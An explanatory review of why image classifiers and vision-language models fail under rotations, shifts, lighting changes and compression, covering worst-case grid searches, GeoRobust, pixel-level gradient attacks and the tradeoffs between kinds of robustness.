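# Why image models fail under rotations, lighting changes and other natural transformations that people ignore

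## Which image changes are meant, and how is sensitivity to them measured?

Image-recognition models sort photographs into categories or answer questions about them. Many change their answer when a picture changes in a way that a person would ignore, for instance because the photographer tilted the camera or stood a little further to the left. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) tested Google's Inception-v3 classifier on computer-rendered pictures of a fire truck. The classifier labeled the upright truck "fire truck" with a confidence of 0.99. It labeled the truck "school bus" and "fireboat" in more unusual poses, each with a confidence of 0.98.

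### What a model returns

*Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) defines a classifier as a function from the pixels of an image to one of k labels. Inception-v3 first computes 1,000 probabilities, one for each category in ImageNet, the collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs from which it learned. The label is the category with the highest probability, and the confidence is that probability. A label can therefore change because two nearly tied categories switch order, or because the probability of the correct category falls sharply.

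Inception-v3 is a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position of the image, layer after layer, and then pools the results. Kunihiko Fukushima, who described an early network of this kind in the 1980s, argued that shifting the pattern would not change the network's final response. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, trace the later faith in such networks partly to that argument. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into patches and relates them by attention, which lets the description of each patch draw on all the others.

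Vision-language models take both images and text as input. Some, such as CLIP, score how well a picture and a caption match. Others answer questions in words and usually have a vision encoder joined to a language model by a layer between them. Testers often give these question-answering models multiple-choice questions, so that the chosen option can be treated like a classifier's label.

### Four families of change

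Natural perturbations are changes that ordinary viewing could produce and that don't change the correct answer. A pixel-level attack, by contrast, is a small change to individual pixel values, computed to make the model err. Researchers usually limit the size of these changes with an ℓp norm, which measures how far apart two images are, pixel by pixel. The ℓ∞ norm, for example, is the largest change to any single pixel value. These norms are poorly suited to rotations. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) point out in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* that a slightly turned photograph looks much the same to a person but can be far from the original in any ℓp norm.

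The first family moves the flat image around: in-plane rotation, shift and scaling. A rotation by an angle θ followed by a shift of (a, b) sends the pixel at (u, v), counted from the centre, to

u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + a

v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + b

Rotating a square image by 90 degrees only rearranges its pixels, so no detail is lost. After a 10-degree rotation, most pixels fall between grid points, so the software has to average neighbouring pixels, which softens fine detail. The corners also leave the frame, and something has to fill the gaps. Engstrom and colleagues filled them with black, while Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, enlarged the canvas to keep the whole picture inside it.

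Shifts raise a similar difficulty, because each of the three procedures below gives up some information or some realism, and a result can depend on which one the testers chose. In a cyclic shift, pixels pushed off one side of the image reappear on the other. This preserves every pixel, but no camera produces such a change. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, imitate a slight turn of the camera by cutting a 224-by-224-pixel window out of a larger picture and moving the window, so that one column of pixels is lost and a new one is added. Azulay and Weiss also tried shrinking the photograph and placing it on a larger black background. This keeps the whole photograph in both versions but adds borders that few training images have.

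Viewpoint changes form the second family. When the camera moves around an object, some surfaces disappear and others come into view, so each picture contains information that the other lacks. Moving the pixels of a single photograph therefore cannot produce the new view. Researchers need either several photographs or a renderer, which is a program that computes an image from the object's shape and surface, the background, the camera and the lights. Alcorn and colleagues varied six numbers in their renderer, three for the object's position and three for its orientation.

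The third family is lighting and colour, where editing a photograph has different effects from changing the scene. Darkening a photograph loses little information as long as the pixel values stay within range, but any area that reaches pure black loses its detail permanently. Converting it to grey removes all colour. Moving a lamp changes the image more, because shadows and highlights shift across the object and may hide one part while revealing another.

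Mild processing, the fourth family, covers what happens to a picture between the camera and the model, such as resizing or JPEG compression. JPEG compression makes files smaller by discarding fine detail. *RECAP* (2026) tests vision-language models on JPEG images, where a quality setting of 70 causes a nearly imperceptible change and a setting of 10 produces pronounced blocks.

How bad a picture looks to a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for a model, so each kind of change needs its own test. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) applied 49 kinds of change to the images shown to vision-language models. On a general test of perception, averaged over nine models, a strong reduction in brightness lowered accuracy by 1.6 percentage points, while the mildest setting of "glass blur", which jumbles nearby pixels as frosted glass would, lowered it by 8.1.

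### Invariance, equivariance and the question asked

A model f is invariant to a transformation g if f(gx) = f(x) for every image x: the output stays the same. It is equivariant if the output changes in a predictable way that matches the transformation. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, express this as

φ(gx) ≈ M φ(x)

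where φ(x) is the list of numbers that a network computes from the image, and M is a map that depends on the transformation but must be the same for all images. Invariance is the special case in which M changes nothing. Lenc and Vedaldi also want M to be simple, ideally linear, and with good reason. If φ keeps enough information to reconstruct the image, then some M always exists: reconstruct the image, turn it, and compute φ again. Without the demand for simplicity the definition would exclude very little.

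Whether a model should be invariant or equivariant depends on the task. Deciding whether a picture contains a dog calls for invariance to rotation. Marking the pixels that belong to the dog calls for equivariance, meaning that the marked region turns with the picture. Identifying which way is up also requires an answer that follows the rotation, which a fully invariant model cannot give. *Learning Invariances in Neural Networks* (Benton, Finzi and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this with photographs of faces turned by various angles. A network designed to be rotation-invariant could not learn to report the angle because its design had removed that information.

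*RotBench* (Niu, Cho and colleagues, 2025) tests whether vision-language models can tell if a photograph has been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Human evaluators averaged above 97% on a subset of the images. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, leading models of that year, did not answer reliably, and no model could dependably tell 90 degrees from 270. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) found that many vision-language models could read an image both upright and upside down, yet could not work out from the upright version what it would look like after a half turn. Recognizing rotated images well is therefore weak evidence that a model keeps track of the rotation.

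A changed answer is not always an error, because rotating an image can change the correct answer. Rosenfeld and colleagues contrast "Is there an elephant in the room?", whose answer should stay the same after a rotation, with "Is the ball on the left blue?", whose answer might change. The size of the rotation also matters. A slightly tilted handwritten 6 is still a 6, but a model that reads an upside-down 6 as a 9 has made no mistake. *Robustness of Similarity-based Positional Encoding Under Rotations* (2026) lists 2 and 5 as another pair that rotation can confuse. Such ambiguity is one reason to restrict tests to modest angles, and both Engstrom and colleagues and Rosenfeld and colleagues stop at 30 degrees in either direction.

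Invariance may also hold for some images and fail for others. Azulay and Weiss call a system fully invariant to shifts if it treats any pattern and its shifted copy alike, and partially invariant if it does so only for patterns that resemble its training images. Both kinds of system would pass a test that used only photographs similar to the training images.

### Average, worst case and consistency

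Suppose a tester has a set of labelled images and a set of allowed transformations, such as all rotations up to 30 degrees. Let c(i, t) be 1 if the model labels image i correctly after transformation t, and 0 if it does not. Let s(i, t) be 1 if the model's label after the transformation is the same as its label for the untouched image, right or wrong, and 0 otherwise. Then

random-transformation accuracy = meanᵢ meanₜ c(i, t)

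worst-case accuracy = meanᵢ minₜ c(i, t)

consistency = meanᵢ meanₜ s(i, t)

The minimum in the second line means that an image counts as correct only if the model gets it right under every allowed transformation.

Average accuracy and worst-case accuracy can differ greatly. Suppose a model is tested on 100 photographs at ten angles each, and it fails on each photograph at exactly one angle. It is right in 900 of 1,000 trials, so its average accuracy is 90%. Its worst-case accuracy is 0%, because every photograph has an angle at which it fails. If the same 100 errors instead came from ten photographs that fail at all ten angles, both average and worst-case accuracy would be 90%. Low worst-case accuracy with a high average therefore means that the errors are spread over many images that the model can usually recognise. The average is the relevant figure for somebody who takes one picture at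 a random angle. The worst case matters more when a moving camera passes through many angles and a single error does harm, or when someone else picks the angle.

With only two directions of shift and one angle of rotation, a grid search for the worst transformation is feasible, and Engstrom and colleagues tried 5 × 5 × 31 = 775 combinations. The grid can miss failures between its points, so the true worst-case accuracy may be lower than the reported one, but not higher. They also used a method that needs less computation, "worst-of-k", which tries k random transformations and keeps the most damaging one.

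Worst-case figures also depend heavily on which changes the tester allows. Shifman and Weiss report both consistency and a worst-case figure, the share of images whose label survives every allowed shift. As the shift size grew from one pixel to nine, the consistency of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, fell only from 94.5% to 91.6%, while its worst-case figure fell from 86.5% to 69.8%. Worst-case figures from different studies are therefore hardly comparable unless the studies allowed the same changes.

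Consistency can be measured without correct labels, but a model that calls every picture a dog scores 100%. Accuracy can stay nearly the same even when many individual answers change. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) found that small shifts of the image turned 694 of a vision-language model's correct answers wrong and 618 of its wrong answers right, so its accuracy barely changed. They therefore report the share of perturbed images on which the answer flips, 6.2% for shifts, and the share of original images with at least one flip, 16.8%.

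Models that answer in words often choose them partly at random, so an answer may change even when the image does not. Rosenfeld and colleagues switched the randomness off, and Wani and colleagues compared the probabilities that the model assigned to a fixed list of answers. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, deliberately counted this random variation as unreliability. On easy questions, the five best of 18 current models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to answer four closely related questions correctly four times each. A gap between average and worst-case performance therefore persists in the strongest models. The variants changed names, wording or visual layout but did not include systematic rotations of photographs, so the result does not show how much of the gap image transformations would cause.

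### The first measurements

Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Manitest*, approached the problem from the other end and asked how large a transformation has to be before the label changes. Their score for an image I is

min d(e, τ) / ‖I‖, over all transformations τ that change the label

where e stands for leaving the image alone and ‖I‖ is the overall magnitude of its pixel values. The average over many images is the classifier's score, and a higher score means more invariance. Since degrees and pixels have no common unit, the distance d adds up the small differences between successive images on the way from the original to the transformed version, along the shortest such route. The search works outward from the original and stops at the first transformation that changes the label.

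On handwritten digits, Fawzi and Frossard compared a convolutional network with a classifier whose features were designed to be stable under small deformations. Their error rates were almost the same, 0.7% and 0.8%, but the network scored 1.7 for invariance to shifts and the other classifier scored 2.1. On small colour photographs, the transformation needed to change a three-layer network's answer was hardly perceptible for a typical image. Engstrom and colleagues credit Fawzi and Frossard's work as the first, to their knowledge, to show that small rotations and shifts can fool neural networks. *Geometric robustness of deep networks* (2017) extended the search for such transformations to networks trained on ImageNet. Its algorithm, ManiFool, transforms an image geometrically, step by step, towards the point where the label changes. In the same year, Engstrom and colleagues found that an attacker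 rarely needs such an algorithm, because trying a few random rotations and shifts is usually enough to cause an error. In 2018, Azulay and Weiss applied a fixed geometric change of one pixel to every image, without searching, and in some of their tests this altered the label nearly 30% of the time. Later that year, Alcorn and colleagues rotated the objects themselves in three dimensions instead of transforming the flat image.

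## How much do small rotations and shifts of a photograph lower accuracy?

Much of the later work on this question starts from a measurement that Engstrom and colleagues posted in 2017 and published in revised form in 2019. They counted the images that classifiers trained in the usual way mislabelled under at least one modest combination of rotation and shift. The images came from MNIST (grey handwritten digits, 28 pixels on a side), CIFAR-10 (colour photographs in ten categories, 32 pixels on a side) and ImageNet (photographs, 299 pixels on a side). All the classifiers were convolutional networks, and the one for ImageNet was a ResNet-50.

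### The worst of 775 transformations

Given an image x with the correct label y, the attacker looks for an angle θ and a shift (a, b) that satisfy

label of T(x; a, b, θ) ≠ y, with |θ| ≤ 30° and |a|, |b| ≤ s

Here T is the rotation and shift defined earlier. The limit s was 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 pixels for ImageNet. Engstrom and colleagues describe these limits as roughly 10% of the image size, although the ImageNet limit is 8%. They used 31 angles, two degrees apart, and five shifts along each axis, which for ImageNet were -24, -12, 0, 12 and 24 pixels. One of the 775 combinations leaves the image unchanged, so an image passes only if the model also labels the original correctly.

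| Accuracy of standard models (%) | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched images | 99.3 | 92.6 | 76.0 |
| One random rotation and shift | 94.2 | 60.9 | 63.4 |
| Worst of ten random tries | 73.3 | 20.1 | 47.8 |
| Worst of all 775 combinations | 26.0 | 2.8 | 31.4 |
| Worst shift, no rotation | 89.8 | 66.2 | 60.4 |
| Worst rotation, no shift | 71.0 | 24.7 | 45.0 |

Of the ImageNet photographs that the model originally labelled correctly, about 59% were mislabelled under at least one combination of rotation and shift. On CIFAR-10 the figure was 97%. A single random combination lowered accuracy on ImageNet by 12.6 percentage points, compared with 44.5 points for the worst combination for each photograph. Even 12.6 points may overstate the drop a casual photographer would notice, because large tilts were as likely as small ones in the random test, and most people hold a camera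 close to level.

Rotation lowered accuracy more than shifting in all three collections, but this comparison depends on the limits chosen, since there is no standard way to equate a 30-degree rotation with a 24-pixel shift. On ImageNet, the two losses roughly add up. The worst shift alone lowered accuracy by 15.5 points, the worst rotation alone by 31.0, and the two together by 44.5.

With the MNIST digits, by contrast, the worst shift caused errors on about 10% of them and the worst rotation on about 29%, so at most 39% failed under either one alone. Yet 74% failed under some combination, which means at least a third of the digits failed only when the two were combined. A tester who tried shifts and rotations separately would have concluded that the model was fairly robust.

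The models in the table were already trained with a partial remedy for shifts. Standard training for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet includes random cropping, which moves the object around the frame from one training step to the next. When Engstrom and colleagues trained an ImageNet model without it, accuracy on untouched photographs fell to 70.8%, and worst-case accuracy fell from the 31.4% in the table to 16.5%.

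### Ten random tries

An attacker can lower accuracy without trying all 775 combinations. The "worst-of-10" attack tries ten random transformations and keeps the most damaging one. The tries are independent, and the attack needs only the model's outputs, not its design or weights. It lowered ImageNet accuracy to 47.8%. A search that followed the model's gradients for 200 steps lowered accuracy less.

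The result also implies that the errors cluster on certain ImageNet photographs, including the 24% that the model misclassified before any transformation. If every photograph had the same 63.4% chance of being classified correctly after a random transformation, the model would classify only about 1% of them correctly under all ten transformations, but it did so for 47.8%.

Suppose that a share p of the allowed transformations makes the model fail on a given image. Ten independent tries will then find a failure with probability

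1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

Ten random tries have about an 89% chance of finding a failure in an image that fails at 20% of the grid points, but only about a 10% chance if it fails at 1%. Engstrom and colleagues counted the failing grid points for each image and found that most images had only a small number, while a significant fraction failed at 20% or more of the grid. For the MNIST model, about one in ten of the digits it had labelled correctly failed at this higher rate. Ten tries miss most of the images with few failing points, which largely explains why testing the full grid lowered ImageNet accuracy by another 16 points.

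### Cropping and black corners

The procedure itself might cause some of these errors. The predicted label could change because part of the object has left the frame, or because the model was not trained on photographs with black corners.

To test the effect of missing content, Engstrom and colleagues put each image on a "black canvas", a margin wide enough to keep the whole picture in view after any allowed transformation. They trained new models on the padded images so that an unfamiliar margin would not cause errors. Even with the whole picture in view, the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy fell from 91.8% on untouched images to 6.6% in the worst case. The ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 73.6% to 15.4%, about half the worst-case accuracy of the ImageNet model without the canvas.

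For shifts alone, worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 83.4% with the canvas and 66.2% without it, which suggests that lost edges had caused a good part of the original errors. On ImageNet, however, accuracy was lower with the canvas, at 28.0% compared with 60.4%. The canvas may have introduced a new difficulty there, because it gives the photograph a sharp black border. If that border was always in the same place during training, a shift moves it somewhere the model has not seen it. The experiment shows that lost content is not the whole explanation, but it does not measure how much lost content contributes, because the padded models were also trained separately.

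The black canvas adds more black to the image, so it can't show whether the black gaps themselves lower accuracy. To test this on CIFAR-10, Engstrom and colleagues filled the gaps by reflecting the picture at its edges. The standard model's accuracy under one random transformation rose from 60.8% with black gaps to 66.4% with reflected ones, but its worst-case accuracy fell from 8.1% to 5.4%. The main results give 2.8% rather than 8.1% for what appears to be the same test, so only the comparison within this experiment is safe. Black corners seem to account for a modest part of the average loss and none of the worst-case loss.

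The choice of filling matters more once a model has been trained on rotated images. One CIFAR-10 network, trained on randomly rotated and shifted copies with black gaps, had a worst-case accuracy of 59.9% on test images with black gaps, but 40.6% when the gaps were filled by mirroring the image. Part of what it had learned was evidently specific to the black filling, so testing with black gaps would have overstated its tolerance of rotation.

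### Failures at scattered angles

Engstrom and colleagues rotated 50 random ImageNet photographs and recorded the angles at which the model mislabelled each one. These angles fell in separate ranges, with correct answers in between. A model may therefore recognise an object at 10 and 20 degrees but miss it at 15, rather than failing only beyond a certain angle.

This pattern makes testing harder. Correct answers at both ends of a range are weak evidence that the model is correct in between, and repeatedly halving the interval will not reliably locate a limit, because there may be no single limit. Fawzi and Frossard's score measures the distance to the nearest failure, but not whether the model fails there for only a degree or two or across a wide range.

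### Newer classifiers

Vision transformers, which arrived after the original experiments, divide an image into fixed patches, so moving a photograph by half a patch changes the content of every patch. This gave reason to expect that small shifts would lower their accuracy. In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) ran a finer version of the same search, with nine horizontal shifts, nine vertical shifts and 31 angles, or 2,511 combinations for each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They kept the 30-degree limit and the black filling, and allowed shifts of up to 16 pixels in images 384 pixels wide.

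Both vision transformers and convolutional networks were susceptible. Transformers with 16-pixel patches did about as well as convolutional networks of similar size, while those with 32-pixel patches lost considerably more accuracy, so the handicap was the large patches rather than attention itself. The search found errors even in models trained on 300 million images.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*, replaced the fixed grid with a search that concentrates on promising regions. Their program, GeoRobust, treats the allowed angles, shifts and changes of scale as a box and computes the model's margin at its centre:

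margin = score of the correct label − highest score of any other label

A negative margin means a wrong answer. The program then cuts the box into thirds, computes the margin at the centre of each new piece, and keeps dividing the pieces that might still contain a lower value. It chooses these pieces by assuming that the margin cannot change faster than some fixed rate as the image turns or moves. Scattered failures hinder this method less than they hinder one that only follows the margin downward from a starting point, because every region eventually gets divided.

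Wang and colleagues tested 18 ImageNet classifiers with GeoRobust, using rotations of up to 20 degrees, shifts of up to 22.4 pixels and scale changes of up to 10%. The table shows results for some of these classifiers. Swin is a vision transformer that relates patches within local windows, and BEiT is a vision transformer that first learns by filling in hidden parts of images.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Untouched (%) | Worst found (%) |
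|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 24 | 73.6 | 28.2 |
| ResNet-34 | 22 | 64.4 | 10.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 26 | 78.4 | 54.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 60 | 79.4 | 53.8 |
| Vision transformer, 32-pixel patches | 88 | 75.6 | 23.4 |
| Vision transformer, 16-pixel patches | 86 | 81.4 | 41.2 |
| Large vision transformer, 16-pixel patches | 300 | 83.4 | 49.2 |
| Swin | 88 | 80.2 | 34.6 |
| Large BEiT | 230 | 85.6 | 65.6 |

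The best model, large BEiT, lost 20 points of accuracy. Swin lost more than 45, despite being more accurate than ResNet-50 on untouched photographs, so ordinary accuracy is a poor substitute for this test. Wang and colleagues conclude that models with more parameters tend to be more robust, and that adding layers helps more than widening them. The first claim is loosely true, mostly among models of similar design. The accuracies in the table give little support to the second, since ResNet-152 has three times as many layers as ResNet-50 but does no better.

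Differences of a few points deserve caution. When Wang and colleagues compared GeoRobust with other search methods, again on a ResNet-50 and within the same limits, GeoRobust gave a worst-case accuracy of 46% rather than 54%. The model started from 74% on untouched images rather than 78.4%, so the weights or the photographs must have differed. An ordinary grid search also gave 46%, and a large number of random picks gave 49%, which supports the earlier finding that simple methods work well here.

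GeoRobust also estimates how low the margin could fall between the transformations it has tried, assuming the margin never changes more steeply than the steepest change found so far. For large BEiT, the search found no error on 65.6% of the photographs, and the margin stayed positive even on this pessimistic estimate for 58.2%. The gap was much wider for ResNet-50, at 54.0% against 31.1%. The lower figures are not proofs, because the margin might change more steeply somewhere the search has not looked.

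More recent measurements each cover part of the original test. *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) tested shifts without rotations on XCiT, a vision transformer that also contains convolutional layers. It tried 169 shifts of up to six pixels in each direction. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 82.0% to 70.9% for the small version and from 70.4% to 50.9% for the tiny one. Six pixels is under 3% of the width of these images, a far smaller maximum shift than in 2017.

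Those shifts were cyclic, so Michaeli and Soudry also ran a more realistic test with a moving cropping window. They added three publicly available transformers to this comparison, and the plain vision transformer lost the most accuracy of the three. Training on very large image collections has not removed the sensitivity. Shifman and Weiss found in 2024 that a one-pixel shift could markedly alter the internal description of about 40% of test images in models such as DINO-v2.

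The average loss in accuracy is smaller. In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026), VGG16, an older convolutional network, lost about 9 percentage points on ImageNet, averaged over a grid of shifts.

The newest evidence on rotation comes from a different task, estimating an aircraft's position from a picture of the runway, which Theau and Ducoffe (2026) studied in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*. A neural network marks the four corners of the runway, and a geometric calculation turns the marks into a position. Rolling the camera turns the picture but does not move the aircraft, so the estimated position should stay the same. Theau and Ducoffe counted an error of more than 1,000 metres as a failure. They filled the gaps at the edges of the rotated pictures by reflection, so black corners cannot explain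 any failures.

Theau and Ducoffe searched for the most damaging roll on each of 100 runway images, with limits from 2 to 30 degrees either way. GeoRobust found more failures than random sampling at every limit, while a gradient-based search found no more than random sampling. When the aircraft was within about 2,600 metres of the runway, allowing rolls of up to about 15 degrees made the system fail on more than 90% of the images. Farther out, the limit had to be about 30 degrees. They associate rolls of 10 to 15 degrees with heavy turbulence and tight approach manoeuvres, and rolls of up to 5 degrees with ordinary crosswinds. In some of the failures, the network may have missed the runway rather than misplaced it, because the test assigned an error of 5,000 metres whenever the network did not find all four corners.

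## How do these failures differ from pixel-level attacks?

Rolling the camera was enough to cause the runway failures, whereas a pixel-level attack requires a computation on the particular model under attack. The experiments give little evidence that a defence against one kind of failure also works against the other, as it might if the two had a common cause.

### Small changes to every value

A colour image stores a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 255. A common budget for a pixel-level attack is 8/255, which lets the attacker raise or lower each value by up to 8 levels. To choose the directions, the attacker computes the gradient of the model's loss, a number that grows as the model's probability for the correct label falls. The gradient gives, for every value in the image, how fast the loss would rise if that value rose. The simplest attack, which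 Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, describe as background to their own, takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(x, y))

where ε is the budget and y the correct label. Stronger attacks take several smaller steps and pull back any value that has moved beyond the budget. Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues, in *Can we have it all?*, used ten steps of 2/255 on colour images, from a random starting point.

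Pixel-level attacks can make ordinary models misclassify nearly every image. In *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022) used a 20-step attack that changed each pixel value by at most about 8/255. It lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 93.7% to 0.0%, while a search over 300 rotations and shifts lowered it to 25.9%.

A pixel-level attack is powerful because it can change so many values. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 values, while a rotation and shift has three parameters. Suppose, for simplicity, that a model's score for the correct label is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of equal magnitude w. An attacker who moves every value by ε in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by εnw. Random noise of the same size pushes the score down at some pixels and up at others,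 so it typically changes the total by only about ε√n·w. For 268,203 values, the attacker's change has about 518 times the effect of the noise. Real networks are not weighted sums, but they often behave almost like one close to a given image.

A pixel-level attack depends on coordinated changes across pixels, so camera noise rarely has the same effect. Rotations and shifts don't have to be coordinated this way, since even random ones lower accuracy.

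The two kinds of change also differ in size, as measured by an ℓp norm. If an image of vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, is shifted sideways by one pixel, every black pixel becomes white and every white pixel black. This is the largest ℓ∞ change possible, about 32 times the 8/255 budget, yet a person still sees the same stripes. Photographs are less extreme, but one sharp edge is enough to produce a large ℓ∞ change. When Rowe and colleagues scaled, rotated and shifted every image in the CIFAR-10 test set, none of the results fell within the usual ℓp budgets. Raising the budget to cover such changes would not solve the problem, because a budget of 255/255 would let the attacker replace the photograph with any other picture.

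### Why following the gradient fails

Grid search works for rotations and shifts but is impractical for pixel values, because even two options for each of 268,203 values would give 2 to the power of 268,203 images. Pixel-level attackers therefore rely on gradients, which also seem to work for rotations. Averaging neighbouring pixels makes the rotated image change smoothly with the angle, so the software can compute how a slightly larger angle or shift would change the loss.

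Engstrom and colleagues ran their 200-step search this way, starting at a random point and moving by 1% of the allowed range at each step. The table compares the result with one random transformation and with the full grid. "Pixel-trained" models were trained on images altered by a pixel-level attack, which is a form of adversarial training.

| Accuracy (%) | One random try | Gradient search | All 775 combinations |
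|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 94.2 | 79.8 | 26.0 |
| MNIST, pixel-trained | 88.0 | 81.2 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 60.9 | 62.7 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10, pixel-trained | 58.3 | 33.2 | 6.0 |
| ImageNet, standard | 63.4 | 63.1 | 31.4 |

For the standard CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, 200 gradient steps did about as much damage as one random guess.

To find out why, Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss of a few images against the rotation angle and a sideways shift. The plots had many separate peaks, most of them low. A search that only moves uphill stops at the nearest peak, where the model may still label the image correctly. The MNIST plots had fewer peaks but large flat regions, where the gradient gives the search almost no direction. The loss for pixel-level attacks also has many peaks, but earlier experiments had found that they tend to be similar in height, so it matters little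 which one the search reaches.

Engstrom and colleagues suspect that the small number of parameters is part of the problem. A search stuck at a low peak in the loss can change only the angle and two shifts, whereas an attacker with 268,203 values to change will more often find a direction that still raises the loss. Consistent with this, Sun, Li and Lin (2021) report in *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* that their plots of the loss became much smoother when they let every pixel move a little on its own in addition to rotating and shifting the image. This evidence is suggestive at best, because such plots show only a thin slice of a space with thousands of dimensions.

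A gradient search can even rank models in the wrong order. On MNIST, it makes the pixel-trained model look slightly more robust than the standard one, but the full grid shows that the pixel-trained model has far lower accuracy than the standard one. The error is reversed on CIFAR-10, where the pixel-trained model looks much worse under gradient search but is slightly ahead on the full grid. A study that tests rotations only with gradient search therefore needs a check against random or exhaustive search.

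### Does protection against one kind carry over?

The fall to 1.2% on MNIST is the clearest sign that it does not. The pixel-trained model still labelled 98.7% of untouched digits correctly, so testing on those alone would not have revealed the problem. Nearly all the harm came from shifts. Under the worst shift alone, the model's accuracy was 34.1%, compared with 89.8% for the standard model. Under the worst rotation alone, the two models were about equal, at 72.0% and 71.0%.

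Two later studies repeated the comparison with other networks, using the same limits of 30 degrees and 3 pixels. One was Tramèr and Boneh's *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*. The other, by Rowe and colleagues, used a coarser grid.

| Worst-case accuracy under rotation and shift (%) | Standard | Pixel-trained |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Engstrom and colleagues | 26.0 | 1.2 |
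| MNIST, Tramèr and Boneh | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| MNIST, Rowe and colleagues | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| CIFAR-10, Engstrom and colleagues | 2.8 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh | 5.9 | 8.9 |
| CIFAR-10, Rowe and colleagues | 25.9 | 18.5 |

The large loss on MNIST did not recur in the later studies, because the accuracy of their standard models was already so low that it could hardly fall further. On CIFAR-10, pixel training raised accuracy by about three points in two studies and lowered it by seven in the third. It gave no useful protection in any of the six comparisons, but these results don't show that it generally makes rotation failures worse.

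Training a model to withstand rotations and shifts does not necessarily protect it from pixel-level attacks. Tramèr and Boneh trained one model on MNIST and another on CIFAR-10, using rotations and shifts chosen to cause errors. The models' worst-case accuracy under such changes was 94.6% and 82.5% respectively, but both scored 0.0% under a pixel-level attack.

### Smooth distortions of the pixel grid

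Moving pixels around does not by itself make a change behave like a rotation. Xiao and colleagues gave each pixel of the new image its own small displacement, sideways and up or down. The software reads the colour for that pixel from the displaced position in the original, averaging the four nearest pixels where necessary. The attacker then uses gradients to minimise

(a term that falls as the model moves towards a chosen wrong label) + τ × (a penalty on differences between neighbouring displacements)

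The penalty, weighted by τ, keeps the distortion smooth, so edges bend slightly instead of breaking up. A 299-by-299 image has 178,802 displacements to choose, two for each pixel. That number is much closer to a pixel-level attack's than to a rotation's, and following the gradient works here. On undefended MNIST and CIFAR-10 models, the attack produced the chosen wrong label in 98.8% to 100% of cases.

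People hardly noticed the distortions. Xiao and colleagues showed 93 online participants an original photograph and its distorted copy side by side for two seconds, then asked which looked more realistic. The participants chose the distorted copy in 47% of 2,740 judgments, where 50% would mean they could not tell the two apart. Cameras and handwriting also produce smooth distortions, but Xiao and colleagues optimised theirs against a known model, so the success of these distortions is weak evidence of how often ordinary ones cause errors.

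Training against pixel-level attacks gives some protection against the flow attack, cutting its success rate to between 28% and 50%, depending on the model and the training method. The pixel-level attacks that Xiao and colleagues tried on the same models succeeded in at most 23% of cases. The two sets of figures are not exactly comparable as measures of strength, because the flow attack uses a penalty rather than a fixed limit, so its success also depends on the weight τ.

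Training a model against smooth distortions helps much less against pixel-level attacks. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet-50 models on 100 ImageNet categories and tested them with 32 attacks of five types. Training against large smooth distortions improved accuracy on them but lowered it on all the other types, including three pixel-level attacks with different norms.

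Kang and colleagues also warn that such comparisons depend on the distortion sizes chosen. They could make the smooth distortions look stronger than they were by choosing mismatched ranges. They therefore tested each type at sizes from nearly harmless to severe, and drew only conclusions that did not depend on how sizes were matched across types.

### Do the two kinds of robustness conflict?

Tramèr and Boneh proved that, in a toy problem, robustness to pixel-level attacks conflicts with robustness to rotations and shifts, so improving one damages the other. Each "image" has one strong pixel that reliably indicates the label and d faint ones whose average values lean towards the correct label by a small amount η. An attacker who can change each value by 2η turns every faint pixel's average from +η to −η, but barely affects the strong pixel. An attacker who can rotate and shift the image can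 move the strong pixel to any of N positions (N = 49 for shifts of up to 3 pixels each way).

A classifier that relies on the strong pixel resists the pixel-level attack but fails when that pixel moves. One that ignores those N positions and adds up the remaining faint pixels resists the movement but fails under the pixel-level attack. Tramèr and Boneh showed that the error rate of any classifier, averaged over the two attacks, is at least

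1/2 − (a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N)

and with two labels, guessing gives 1/2.

Kamath and colleagues proved a related result for a strong pixel that stays in the centre while the faint ones rotate around it. If the strong pixel matches the label with probability p, and A and S are the accuracies under pixel-level attack and random rotation, then

S ≤ (1 − A) · p / (1 − p)

This tradeoff weakens as p increases. At p = 0.5, the two accuracies cannot add up to more than 100%, but at p = 0.95, the inequality limits S only when A exceeds about 94.7%. Experiments are needed to determine whether real images contain features that reliable.

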